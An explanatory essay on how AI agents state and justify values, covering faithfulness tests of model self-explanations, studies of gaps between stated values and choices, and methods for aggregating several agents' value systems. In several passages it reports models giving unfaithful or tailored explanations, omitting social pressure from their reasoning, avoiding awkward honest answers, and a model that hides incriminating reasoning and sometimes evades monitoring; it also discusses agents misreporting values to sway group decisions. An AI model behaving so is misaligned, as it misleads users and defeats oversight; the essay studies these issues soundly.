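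Even a clear correction can have more than one explanation. If a user rejects SAM's bus ticket, she may value exercise over speed, or she may have just borrowed a bicycle. SAM would need to change its ranking of her values in the first case and update its facts about her situation in the second. It would have to tell her which reason it had inferred so that she could correct it again if necessary.

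In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose letting people edit an AI's reasoning. A language model would write the arguments and link each to its source, and a separate program would compute which ones to accept. A person could add an argument, remove one or change its strength, and the program would recalculate the conclusion.

The paper's main example is a system that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition the drug treats effectively. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, a reason the drug could harm them. The paper treats this as an attack on the argument that the drug is effective, and the system may then recommend an alternative. But a drug can be effective and still be dangerous for this patient, so the objection should attack the recommendation instead. Otherwise the system will record that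 the drug doesn't work, and anyone who later decides that the risk is worth taking will start from a false premise. People who edit arguments therefore need to see exactly what their objection attacks.

The proposal is a position paper, and Vasileiou and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether inspecting arguments saves time, whether joint decisions contain fewer mistakes, whether people can find and correct errors, and whether the process reduces mental effort. They also note evidence that the format of an explanation affects how well patients and physicians understand it and how much they trust it.

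### Reasons fitted to the listener

An agent that knows what its listener values can use that knowledge to explain itself better or to win approval. Language models are now good at winning approval. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Explaining a decision is a different task, but an agent could use the same skill to get its decision accepted.

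Suppose the planner that puts thrift first tells a health-minded family that it chose soup because soup is healthier than pizza. Soup is healthier, so the family approves, but they are surprised when the planner later buys discounted pizza. They found the explanation persuasive but did not learn from it how the planner decides.

An agent can mention the listener's values without misleading them. SAM is supposed to act on its user's priorities, so an explanation in terms of speed is informative if SAM chose the bus because it thought she cared about speed. The meal planner misled the family because health had little influence on its choice. A company might still be tempted to build such a planner, since the Delft results showed that people placed more trust in agents that seemed to share their values.

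One reply is that making arguments contestable lets people see the premises behind them. In a system like the one Vasileiou and colleagues propose, the planner would have to submit its arguments and their strengths to the program that computes the conclusion. The family could then add the premise that pizza is on offer and see whether the conclusion changes from soup to pizza. Eloquent wording wouldn't affect the result, because the program uses only the arguments, their strengths and the attacks between them.

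The reply works for the arguments that are displayed. It doesn't help if the language model leaves an argument out, or if the displayed arguments didn't produce the choice. A family also can't test for the pizza offer unless it thinks of it, and a persuasive system could draw attention to premises that don't matter. Vasileiou and colleagues list over-reliance among the problems to solve.

A tester can catch some tailoring without looking inside the agent by having the planner explain the same dinner to a family that puts health first and to one that puts saving money first. The wording and level of detail may reasonably differ. But if the planner tells the first family that health was the deciding factor and the second that price was, it has misinformed at least one of them.

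## Checking that the stated values are the ones that drove the choice

A planner that gives both families the same explanation may still be giving them a false one. Suppose planner B, which gives health a weight of 0.2 and thrift 0.8, tells everyone that it chose soup because soup is healthier than pizza. An explanation is *faithful* if it names the considerations that in fact produced the choice, and this one doesn't. It could have gone wrong in three ways:

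- The planner is *mistaken*. It tried to report its own weights and got them the wrong way round.
- The planner *composed the reason afterwards*. A separate program saw that dinner was soup and wrote a plausible reason for soup without looking at the weights.
- The planner means to *mislead*. It has the right weights to hand, and names health because the family will approve.

The family reads the same sentence in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, better self-knowledge would correct a mistaken planner but wouldn't stop one that means to mislead.

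### Recomputing a choice

CAVA and the care robot both use the same arguments to make a choice and to explain it. A recipient who has the values, the facts and the rules for attacks can rerun the calculation and see whether it gives the same choice. This is a strong check only if the published inputs are the ones the agent used. For example, planner B could publish planner A's weights instead of its own, and anyone who recomputed tonight's dinner would still get soup, so the check would not reveal the substitution.

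An agent can also honestly report inputs that are wrong. Recomputing a uHelp decision with the formula for balanced give and take would confirm it, even though the formula rewards the opposite of what the single mothers wanted. Errors in learned inputs are harder to spot because nobody wrote down in words what those inputs should be.

A language model's explanation of its choice may not describe the computation that produced it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites evidence that such explanations sometimes systematically fail to describe the factors that determined a decision. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models over 600 trolley problems, dilemmas in which saving some people means harming others. The models tended to appeal to duties in their written reasoning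 but shifted towards consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. Someone who read only the later explanations would get a different idea of the models' values than someone who read the reasoning, and both texts might not describe what caused the answer.

Models can report some of their priorities, though not precisely. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, but the training examples never stated these weights. The researchers estimated each model's learned weights from its new choices. In separate sessions, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

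The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training on choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports weren't just guesses about what most people like. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the trained models' correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, even for characters the examples left out. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a model would put roughly a third of pairs of attributes in the wrong order at 0.54 and roughly a quarter at 0.74, which is a high error rate for an auditor who needs exact priorities.

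### Three tests of one explanation

Suppose planners A and B both say they chose soup because it is healthier. The statement is faithful for A, which gives health a weight of 0.8. A tester who can't see the weights can still tell the planners apart by changing the facts. Each cell below gives the planner's choice, then its totals for soup and pizza.

| Situation | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
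| Original dinner | Soup (7.8, 3.4) | Soup (7.2, 4.6) |
| Soup's health score falls from 8 to 3 | Soup (3.8, 3.4) | Soup (6.2, 4.6) |
| Soup's health score falls from 8 to 2 | Pizza (3.0, 3.4) | Soup (6.0, 4.6) |
| Pizza is on offer | Soup (7.8, 4.2) | Pizza (7.2, 7.8) |

One test is to change the fact that a planner said mattered and see whether its choice changes. If soup's health score is 3, soup is no healthier than pizza, but planner A still chooses it because it is also cheaper. A tester who stopped there would wrongly reject planner A's faithful explanation. At a score of 2, planner A switches to pizza, while planner B stays with soup even at zero.

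*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes versions of this test for text. In one, the model lists the words that led to its answer, and the tester blanks them out. In another, the model edits the text in a way that should change its answer. The tester then gives the model the edited text and checks whether the answer changes.

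We can make the same request of the planners by asking what would have made them choose pizza. Planner A could truthfully reply "a health score for soup below 2.5", and planner B "a discount that lifts pizza's thrift score above 8.25". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this kind of faithfulness from agreement with the evidence people find relevant. Planner B's reply would be faithful even if a health-minded family thought price was a poor reason.

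One test is whether people can predict an agent's new choices from its stated values. A family that believes health comes first will predict soup on the day of the pizza offer, which is right for planner A and wrong for planner B. The tester also needs to know how well the family predicts without the explanation. If it gets 14 of 20 dinners right from past choices alone and 17 right after reading the explanation, the explanation has halved its errors from six to three.

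A tester can check an agent's stated values by giving it a choice with real consequences. Planner B can say, without giving anything up, that it would trade four points of thrift for one point of health. The tester can then let it spend the family's money on a better soup, which adds one point for health and takes away two for thrift. Planner A would gain 0.4 by buying the soup, but Planner B would lose 1.4, so it refuses despite its claim.

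### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the prediction test to 18 language models. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and calculated

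$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{with} - Acc_{without}}{1 - Acc_{without}},$$

where Acc is the share of correct predictions. This *normalized simulatability gain* is the calculation behind the family's "half of the errors". A negative value means that the explanations made predictions worse.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. To check whether the predictors had learned only which symptoms matter in general, the researchers substituted explanations by other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that its own explanations contained some self-knowledge.

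But all five predictors were wrong for 5–15% of explanations. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A tester who varied only the number of people would have missed this, because the explanation left out the effect of the victims' sex. Testers therefore also need to change facts that supposedly don't matter.

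Unlike that case, most of the misleading explanations don't look like concealment. In predictions of income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether open-weight models, in the reasoning they write before answering, acknowledge hints that could sway their answers. The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules in almost 80% of cases, hints that appealed to their tendency to please in 53.9%, and hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5%. If these rates carry over to disputes about values, an agent that gives in to social pressure may often leave that pressure out of the reasons it gives. The paper also notes work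 suggesting that reasoning can reflect a hint without mentioning it, so some apparent omissions may be failures of detection.

Written reasoning may also be becoming a less reliable record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Most of the evidence comes from such tests, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

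### How large is the gap between stated values and actions?

The reported size of the gap between models' stated values and their actions depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 scenarios, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. For each value, the models then chose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had an alignment rate of only 0.56 out of 1.

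Yet GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice differed in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5%. The alignment rate of 0.56 is an F1 score for detecting "disagree" answers. In its standard form, this score excludes cases where the model agreed both times, which were probably the majority. The model was therefore much more consistent than 0.56 suggests, but its rejections of a value were a poor guide to its choices.

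Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked at the advice models write. They collected 4,941 dilemmas and had models state which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. The models then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning, and another model labelled the values in it. These are the consistency scores on a common set of 500 dilemmas:

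| Model | Direct advice | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning made three of the four models slightly less consistent. The low scores overall are harder to interpret, partly because advice that leaves out an endorsed value counts as neutral towards it. A model that endorses security therefore loses marks for good advice that has no reason to mention security. The labelling model also agreed only moderately well with human annotators (κ ≈ 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), so even a fully consistent model would score below 1.

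Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that how closely a model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on which answers it is allowed to give. They had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, then choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. Each task produced a ranking of the model's values. When the models had to choose one option in both tasks, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. When it could call two values equal or say "it depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firm preferences counted. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and for many of them the correlation fell to zero or below.

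So a low correlation may mean that a model has no complete ranking to report, not that it reports one falsely. A partial order would describe such a model better. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, which often made its choices less consistent with that ranking. A language model therefore can't be relied on to follow a ranking it writes down.

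The choices in these three studies had no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of earlier work such as *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compared general principles with choices in imagined scenarios. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. This gives the choice a consequence, following the logic of what economists call an *incentive-compatible* design, in which people do best by revealing what they really prefer.

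All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The pooled effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. A model that professes honesty could answer every question honestly and still show this pattern, so checking answers one at a time would not reveal it. It is unclear whether a tedious or awkward task is a burden to a language model. But the models' choices determined what they did next, which makes the experiment closer to an agent's situation than a questionnaire is.

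### Conduct compared with a published specification

Developers also state values on their models' behalf. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their own developers' published guidelines, one statement at a time. Anthropic's model scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. Each developer's model also judged the answers in this comparison, although average scores from three different judges were similar. The scores aren't a ranking of the companies' honesty, because a developer can raise its score by promising less.

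Another approach is to look at what models do. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extracted 3,307 values from hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Some appeared consistently, while others varied with the context. A list like this can reveal values that a specification omits, but the values a model expresses may differ from the ones that drive its choices.

When Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, it warned that the model's outputs might not always follow the document. In later work on how Claude's expressed values vary, Anthropic notes earlier findings that Claude behaves somewhat differently in different languages. Someone who has checked a statement of values in English would therefore need to check it again before relying on it in another language.

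### The comparison with people

People's stated reasons are not an obvious standard of faithfulness either. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that people's stated motivations reveal what drives them. It extends the study by Siebert and co-workers, which might suggest that they do, since people's choices added only slightly to what their stated motivations showed.

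In the underlying survey, residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices. To estimate values from the points, the researchers listed which values were relevant to each policy, then gave each value the points of all its policies. Cost-effectiveness was listed for all six, so it received all 100 points and came first however a resident divided them. Anyone could recompute these rankings exactly, but they don't measure how much a resident cared about costs. The choices may look uninformative because of how the researchers matched values to policies.

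The standard of comparison also favoured the motivations. Two evaluators read each resident's choices and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to that person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. On those 122, the method that combined choices and motivations matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone, and motivations alone did almost as well as the combination. So the motivations contain much of what a reader uses to judge someone's values. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right, and if asked, they could have been sincerely mistaken.

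### Honest statements between agents with different owners

Unlike the testers in these studies, a business usually can't question another company's agent as often as it likes. Suppose a bakery is choosing a delivery company, and one company's agent says that it ranks punctuality above fuel costs. This claim is easy to make, and it may win the contract whether or not it is true. None of the studies above tested how to make such a claim credible, but they suggest what the bakery could ask for.

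Before the deliveries, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing the agent's weights and formulas. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone can recompute from the file, and it changes if the file does. When the company later reveals the file, the bakery can be sure that nobody rewrote it to suit the results. The company would also have to log the facts the agent had at each decision so that the bakery could recompute its choices. If the log contains other customers' details, an independent auditor could recompute the choices and report only the result.

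*Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) proposes a simple measure for software that would suit such an audit: the percentage of recorded runs that conform to the stated design. The auditor would have to choose the runs carefully. Suppose an agent says it puts punctuality ahead of fuel costs, and 950 of its 1,000 deliveries conform. Suppose also that the two values called for different routes in only 60 deliveries, and that all 50 failures are among those 60. The agent's conformance is 95%, but it put punctuality first in only 10 of the 60 deliveries where that affected the route.

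A deposit that the company loses if an audit exposes a false statement would give it a reason to be honest. If a false statement earns it €20 and audits expose one in ten, the deposit has to be more than €200. Companies would also lose the deposit when their agents were honestly mistaken, so they might prefer vague statements that no audit could contradict.

The bakery could instead offer two contracts and let the agent choose. One pays €100 per delivery, less €60 if it is late, and the other pays €80 whether or not it is late. A company that expects to be late 10% of the time would average €94 under the first contract, so it should take that one. A company that expects to be late half the time would average only €70 under the first, so it should take the second. Because the wrong choice would lose the company money, its choice is evidence of how punctual it expects to be. But the choice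 doesn't show why, and the company may expect to be punctual because the roads are empty rather than because of its priorities.

A fingerprint or a log is most useful when the published weights are part of the program that chooses the route. If a language model chooses the route, the company can prove which ranking it put in the model's instructions, but Mahajan and colleagues' results give the bakery little reason to expect the model to follow that ranking. The bakery would do better to have ordinary code apply the ranking, or to rely on the delivery record alone. Even a good record wouldn't help if the agent misreported its values to sway a decision it shared with others, because it might never make a choice of its own that exposed the lie.

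## Combining several agents' value systems into one

Suppose three neighbours share a garden with one automatic sprinkler, and each has an agent with its own value system. The sprinkler can only run or stay off, so the agents need a joint decision. They can reach one through *value aggregation*, which combines their value systems into a consensus system that makes the choice. Many compromises are possible, and an *ethical principle* determines which counts as best. For example, one principle minimises the total disagreement, while another minimises the largest disagreement any one agent has with the consensus.

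### Distance to a consensus

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) represent a value system as a list of values, a list of options, a table of how far each option promotes each value (the grounding), and the agent's preferences among the values. They assume that all agents have the same two lists but may have different groundings and preferences. The method combines the agents' groundings separately from their preferences.

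It writes agent i's numbers as a list $T_i$ and looks for the consensus list $T_S$ that minimises

$$U_p = \left[\sum_i w_i \sum_j \left|T_i[j] - T_S[j]\right|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

Here j runs over the entries in the list, and $w_i$ is the influence of agent i. The number p, which is at least 1, represents the ethical principle. As p rises, large gaps between an agent and the consensus count for more relative to small ones. A gap of 0.8 counts eight times as much as a gap of 0.1 when p = 1, and 64 times as much when p = 2. As p approaches infinity, only the largest gap matters, and the formula no longer depends on the agents' influence.

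Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. When each agent supplies a single number and all have equal influence, the consensus is the median for p = 1, the mean for p = 2, and the midpoint between the lowest and highest numbers for p = ∞. For other values of p, the researchers treat the task as a regression problem and solve it with an existing algorithm that always converges.

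### Three agents and one sprinkler

The three agents in the garden give water conservation weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0. Each puts the remainder on keeping the garden watered.

| Principle | Consensus weight on conservation | Gap for each agent | Total gap | Favoured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.80 | 0.10, 0, 0.80 | 0.90 | Conservation |
| p = 2 | 0.57 | 0.33, 0.23, 0.57 | 1.13 | Conservation |
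| p = 3 | 0.50 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.20 | Neither |
| p = ∞ | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.45 | 1.25 | Watered garden |

As p rises, the largest gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.45, while the total gap grows. The favoured value changes at p = 3, so if the sprinkler follows the higher weight, it stays off below that point and turns on above it, even though the agents' priorities haven't changed. A compromise between weights can therefore produce a decision that gives one agent everything it wanted.

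The name "utilitarian" is also questionable. Lera-Leri and colleagues say that p = 1 maximises total welfare, but this is true only if an agent's loss is the distance between its weights and the consensus. Suppose instead that each agent judges the decision by its own weighted score, and that the first two agents each give conservation a weight of 0.6 while the third gives it 0. The p = 1 consensus is the median, 0.6, so the sprinkler stays off. Leaving it off scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2 across the three agents, but running it scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. If agents share a grounding and add up weighted scores in the same units, the mean weights (p = 2) always select the option with the highest total.

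### Results from two surveys

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, treating each country as one agent. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and took the share of citizens who call religion important as the country's weight on religiosity. This is a crude measure, since someone can find religion important and still put permissiveness first, and the researchers offer the results only as an illustration. These are the consensus weights on religiosity:

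| Principle | Countries have equal influence | Influence depends on population |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| p = 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| p = 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| p = ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When a country's influence depends on its population, the consensus favours permissiveness at p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3. Germany, France and Britain are populous and favour permissiveness, but population matters less as p rises. At p = ∞, the consensus is the midpoint between Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94), so the other 32 countries could change their weights to anything within that range without affecting the consensus.

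The 0.504 for p = 1 doesn't establish which value ranks higher. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, lists the weights of all 34 countries. Seventeen are below 0.5 and seventeen above, with Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 in the middle. Every number between those two gives the same total distance, so a consensus of 0.49 would have been just as good but would have favoured permissiveness.

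More than one answer can also be optimal at p = ∞, because the method minimises only the largest gap. The two papers give different consensus figures for how far divorce promotes permissiveness, 0.234 and 0.159. Both are optimal because the largest gap concerns homosexual couples as parents, and any figure for divorce between about −0.02 and 0.33 leaves that gap unchanged. A unique answer is guaranteed only when p is strictly between 1 and infinity.

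The other data came from the Dutch survey on energy policies, called the Participatory Value Evaluation. The researchers combined the estimated rankings of 795 residents, giving each resident equal influence. Here are the consensus positions of the five values, where 1 is the top:

| Principle | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
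| p = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| p = 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| p = 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| p = ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Cost-effectiveness may lead partly because the estimation initially linked it to every policy. At p = ∞, the ranking disappears because the extreme positions for each value average out to the middle. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident and the consensus from three positions to two, but raised the average gap by 8%.

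The consensus groundings lost even more information. Each resident's table uses 1 or 0 to record whether a value is relevant to a policy. No entry was 1 for a majority of residents, so at p = 1 the consensus table contains only zeros. At p = ∞, every entry is 0.5. At p = 2, each entry is the share of residents who linked that value to that policy. For example, 45.2% linked leadership to the policy in which the municipality takes the lead. Only the p = 2 table could help the municipality explain its policy to residents.

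### Who chooses the principle

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to a decision-maker, such as a policymaker. To help, they calculate a *transition point*, the value of p at which the consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. It was about 3 for the Dutch survey and between 2 and 3 for the European one. The decision can change at a different p. In the garden example, the transition point is about 1.7, but the sprinkler stays off until p passes 3. Someone who already knows the agents' weights can decide the outcome by choosing p, so a group would do better to fix p before anyone reports weights.

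Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, want the agents to choose. Their method has four steps:

1. Each agent states how strongly it prefers egalitarianism to utilitarianism, as a number from 0 to 1.
2. A program combines these numbers using p = 1, then 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until the result hardly changes.
3. It averages the results and selects the p whose result is closest to the average.
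4. It uses that p to combine the agents' value preferences and groundings.

The second step tries many values of p because combining opinions about principles also requires a principle. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that this doesn't remove all bias, because the average depends on where the program stops.

Taken literally, the third step selects a p that doesn't depend on which principle the agents prefer. If every agent reversed its answer, for example from 0.9 to 0.1, every combined result would also be reversed, and the same p would be closest to the average. If all the agents gave the same answer, every p would produce the same result, so their answer would have no effect on the choice of p. The published steps contain no other link between the agents' preferences and p.

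Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on 23 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey, using two values, tradition and hedonism, and one action, an EU-wide social benefit scheme. They counted people as egalitarian if they agreed that differences in living standards should be small, although that is an opinion about society, not about how to combine values. The method selected p = 2.5. They then assigned each country's vote to the consensus closest to its own value system, using both a single vote and Borda points, which reward a method for every rival it beats.

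| Method | p | Single votes | Borda points | Median distance from a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical consensus | 2.5 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |
| Transition point | 2.2 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| Several principles at once | – | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |

The hierarchical method won the votes, but its median distance was nearly twice that of the transition point. The two consensus systems were also almost the same, with weights for tradition of 0.36 and 0.35, and support for the scheme of 0 and −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

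The transition point won seven of eight further tests with invented preferences about principles. The hierarchical method won the eighth, in which the agents' principles closely matched their values. Every method received exactly the same votes in that test as in the survey, so the test adds little evidence. Letting agents choose the principle may still make them more willing to accept the result, but the experiments didn't measure this.

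### A value system for each group

Two agents in the garden strongly favour conservation and one gives it no weight at all. None of them gives it a weight of 0.57, and someone who hears only that figure might think that the group mildly favours conservation. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning a value system for each group of like-minded agents, with a single grounding shared by all the groups.

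The program starts with agents' judgements of which of two trajectories better serves each value and which they prefer overall. It places each agent in the group whose weights best predict its preferences, adjusts the weights and the shared grounding, and repeats. As it learns how to act for each group, it also collects agents' comparisons of the new trajectories that come up. It searches for clearly different groups whose weights predict their members' preferences well.

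The researchers tested this in two simulations, a version of the Firefighters environment and one in which a car balances achievement, safety and comfort. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured on comparisons that were not in the program's initial data.

| Measure | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 15, with 5 different value systems | 28, with 14 different value systems |
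| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Agents' preferences that their group's system matched | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Judgements about single values that the shared grounding matched | 95–97% | 75–89% |
| Comparisons on which the two most similar groups differed | 4.9% | 4.4% |

An earlier version that didn't ask new questions during learning matched 91.5% of preferences in Firefighters and 77.1% in the car simulation. The new questions seem to have helped most on the harder task. Some groups were barely distinct, and in some runs two groups with different weights led to the same behaviour. The simulated agents also shared one true grounding, so the tests don't show how well the method would work for people who understand a value differently.

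In the garden, the natural groups are the two agents with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, whose mean is 0.85, and the agent with a weight of 0. Separate systems would work well if each neighbour had their own sprinkler, but with only one, the groups still have to be combined. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest, as future work, finding a consensus within each community and then combining the communities. If both groups in the garden count equally, the mean is 0.425 and the sprinkler runs, but if they count in proportion to their size, the mean is 0.57 again and it stays off.

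### Whether the numbers can be combined

All these calculations assume that a weight of 0.9 means the same thing for every agent. But weights depend on units, as the driver's choice of route showed. Two drivers who always choose the same route can have efficiency weights of 0.67 and 0.5 just because one measures fuel in a unit twice as large. Averaging their weights would treat them as if they disagreed.

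Rankings avoid the problem of units, but averaging positions assumes that the step from first to second place is as large as the step from fourth to fifth. Some people also refuse to trade off certain values at all. Trevorrow and Ajmeri suggest removing non-negotiable matters, such as anything the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits, before aggregating values.

Agents may also ground the same value differently, as the two food-bank agents did. Lera-Leri and colleagues' method allows for this by combining the agents' groundings as well as their preferences. But combining groundings and preferences separately can produce a choice that nobody wants. Suppose neighbours A and B must choose between a hedge and a fence. A cares only about privacy and B only about neighbourliness. Each thinks the hedge better serves the value they care about and the fence better serves the other. Both therefore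 want the hedge, but the combined value system could favour the fence.

| | Weight on privacy | Privacy score (hedge, fence) | Neighbourliness score (hedge, fence) | Total (hedge, fence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Consensus, p = 2 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

Both neighbours prefer the hedge, but the consensus system selects the fence. Averaging gives half the weight to opinions that neither neighbour thought relevant to the choice. If the agents shared a grounding, this couldn't happen at p = 2, because an option that scores higher for everyone also scores higher under the mean weights.

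### When Arrow's theorem applies

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that people sometimes take to mean that no fair way of combining preferences exists. Its actual claim is narrower. It concerns rules that take a complete ranking of at least three items from each of two or more agents (but finitely many) and return a complete ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

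- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every agent ranks one item above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two items depends only on how the agents order those two.
- No single agent's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

The theorem applies to the Dutch survey if the municipality wants a complete ranking of the five values from the residents' rankings alone. Averaging the positions must then break at least one condition, and it breaks the third. Suppose three residents rank cost first, nature second and leadership third, and two rank nature first, cost second and leadership third. Cost leads with an average position of 1.4, against 1.6 for nature. If the last two residents move leadership above cost but keep nature first, the average position of cost becomes 1.8 and nature leads, although no resident has changed how they rank cost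 relative to nature.

The theorem doesn't apply to the sprinkler or the European Values Study, because each involves only two values, and majority voting meets all four conditions when there are only two. The theorem also doesn't apply when agents report weights on a common scale, since the rules Arrow studied use only the order of the items. The economist Amartya Sen later proved that it still applies when the weights have no common scale.

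A group can also avoid the theorem by accepting a partial order. It could rank one value above another only when every agent does. That rule meets all four conditions, but it leaves two values unranked whenever agents disagree about their order.

### False reports

The two residents who put nature first could also have falsely ranked leadership above cost. If they really prefer cost to leadership, an honest ranking puts cost first for the group, while the false one puts nature first. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If a rule selects one winner from three or more options, accepts every ranking, and lets each option win in some case, then unless one agent always gets its way, an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking.

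With numerical weights, an agent's opportunity to gain depends on p. Suppose each agent in the garden wants the consensus to be as close as possible to its own weight.

- *At p = 2*, the agent with a weight of 0.8 can report 1, which raises the consensus from 0.57 to 0.63.
- *At p = ∞*, the agent with a weight of 0.9 can report 1, which raises the consensus from 0.45 to 0.5 and turns a defeat into a tie.
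- *At p = 1*, nobody gains by lying. An agent can move the median only by reporting a number on the other side of it, and the median then moves away from the agent's true weight.

The protection at p = 1 covers a single weight reported by an odd number of agents, but not lies about the principle. The agent that gives conservation no weight would prefer a high p, so it has a reason to call itself egalitarian whatever it believes. Trevorrow and Ajmeri describe how an agent in the minority could exaggerate its egalitarianism in this way to promote its own values. They exclude such lies by assuming that people answer as if they didn't know their own position in society. Companies that compete through their agents are unlikely to answer that way.

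### Changing members

An owner can also influence the consensus by changing who takes part. If the owner of the agent with a weight of 0 registers two copies of it, the weights become 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. At p = 1, the consensus falls from 0.8 to 0, even though every report is true. At p = ∞, the copies make no difference because they don't change the lowest or highest weight. But the consensus at p = ∞ is very sensitive to the departure of an extreme member. If the agent with a weight of 0 leaves the original three agents, the consensus rises from 0.45 to 0.85.

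The European result also depends on which countries are included. If all countries had equal influence, removing Georgia would break the tie at p = 1 and leave Lithuania's 0.48 as the median, so permissiveness would lead. Countries rarely join or leave such a group, but anyone can copy a software agent in seconds. A group that uses p = 1 or p = 2 would therefore have to give each owner a fixed share of influence, however many agents that owner runs.

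## Agreeing on a choice without agreeing on the reasons

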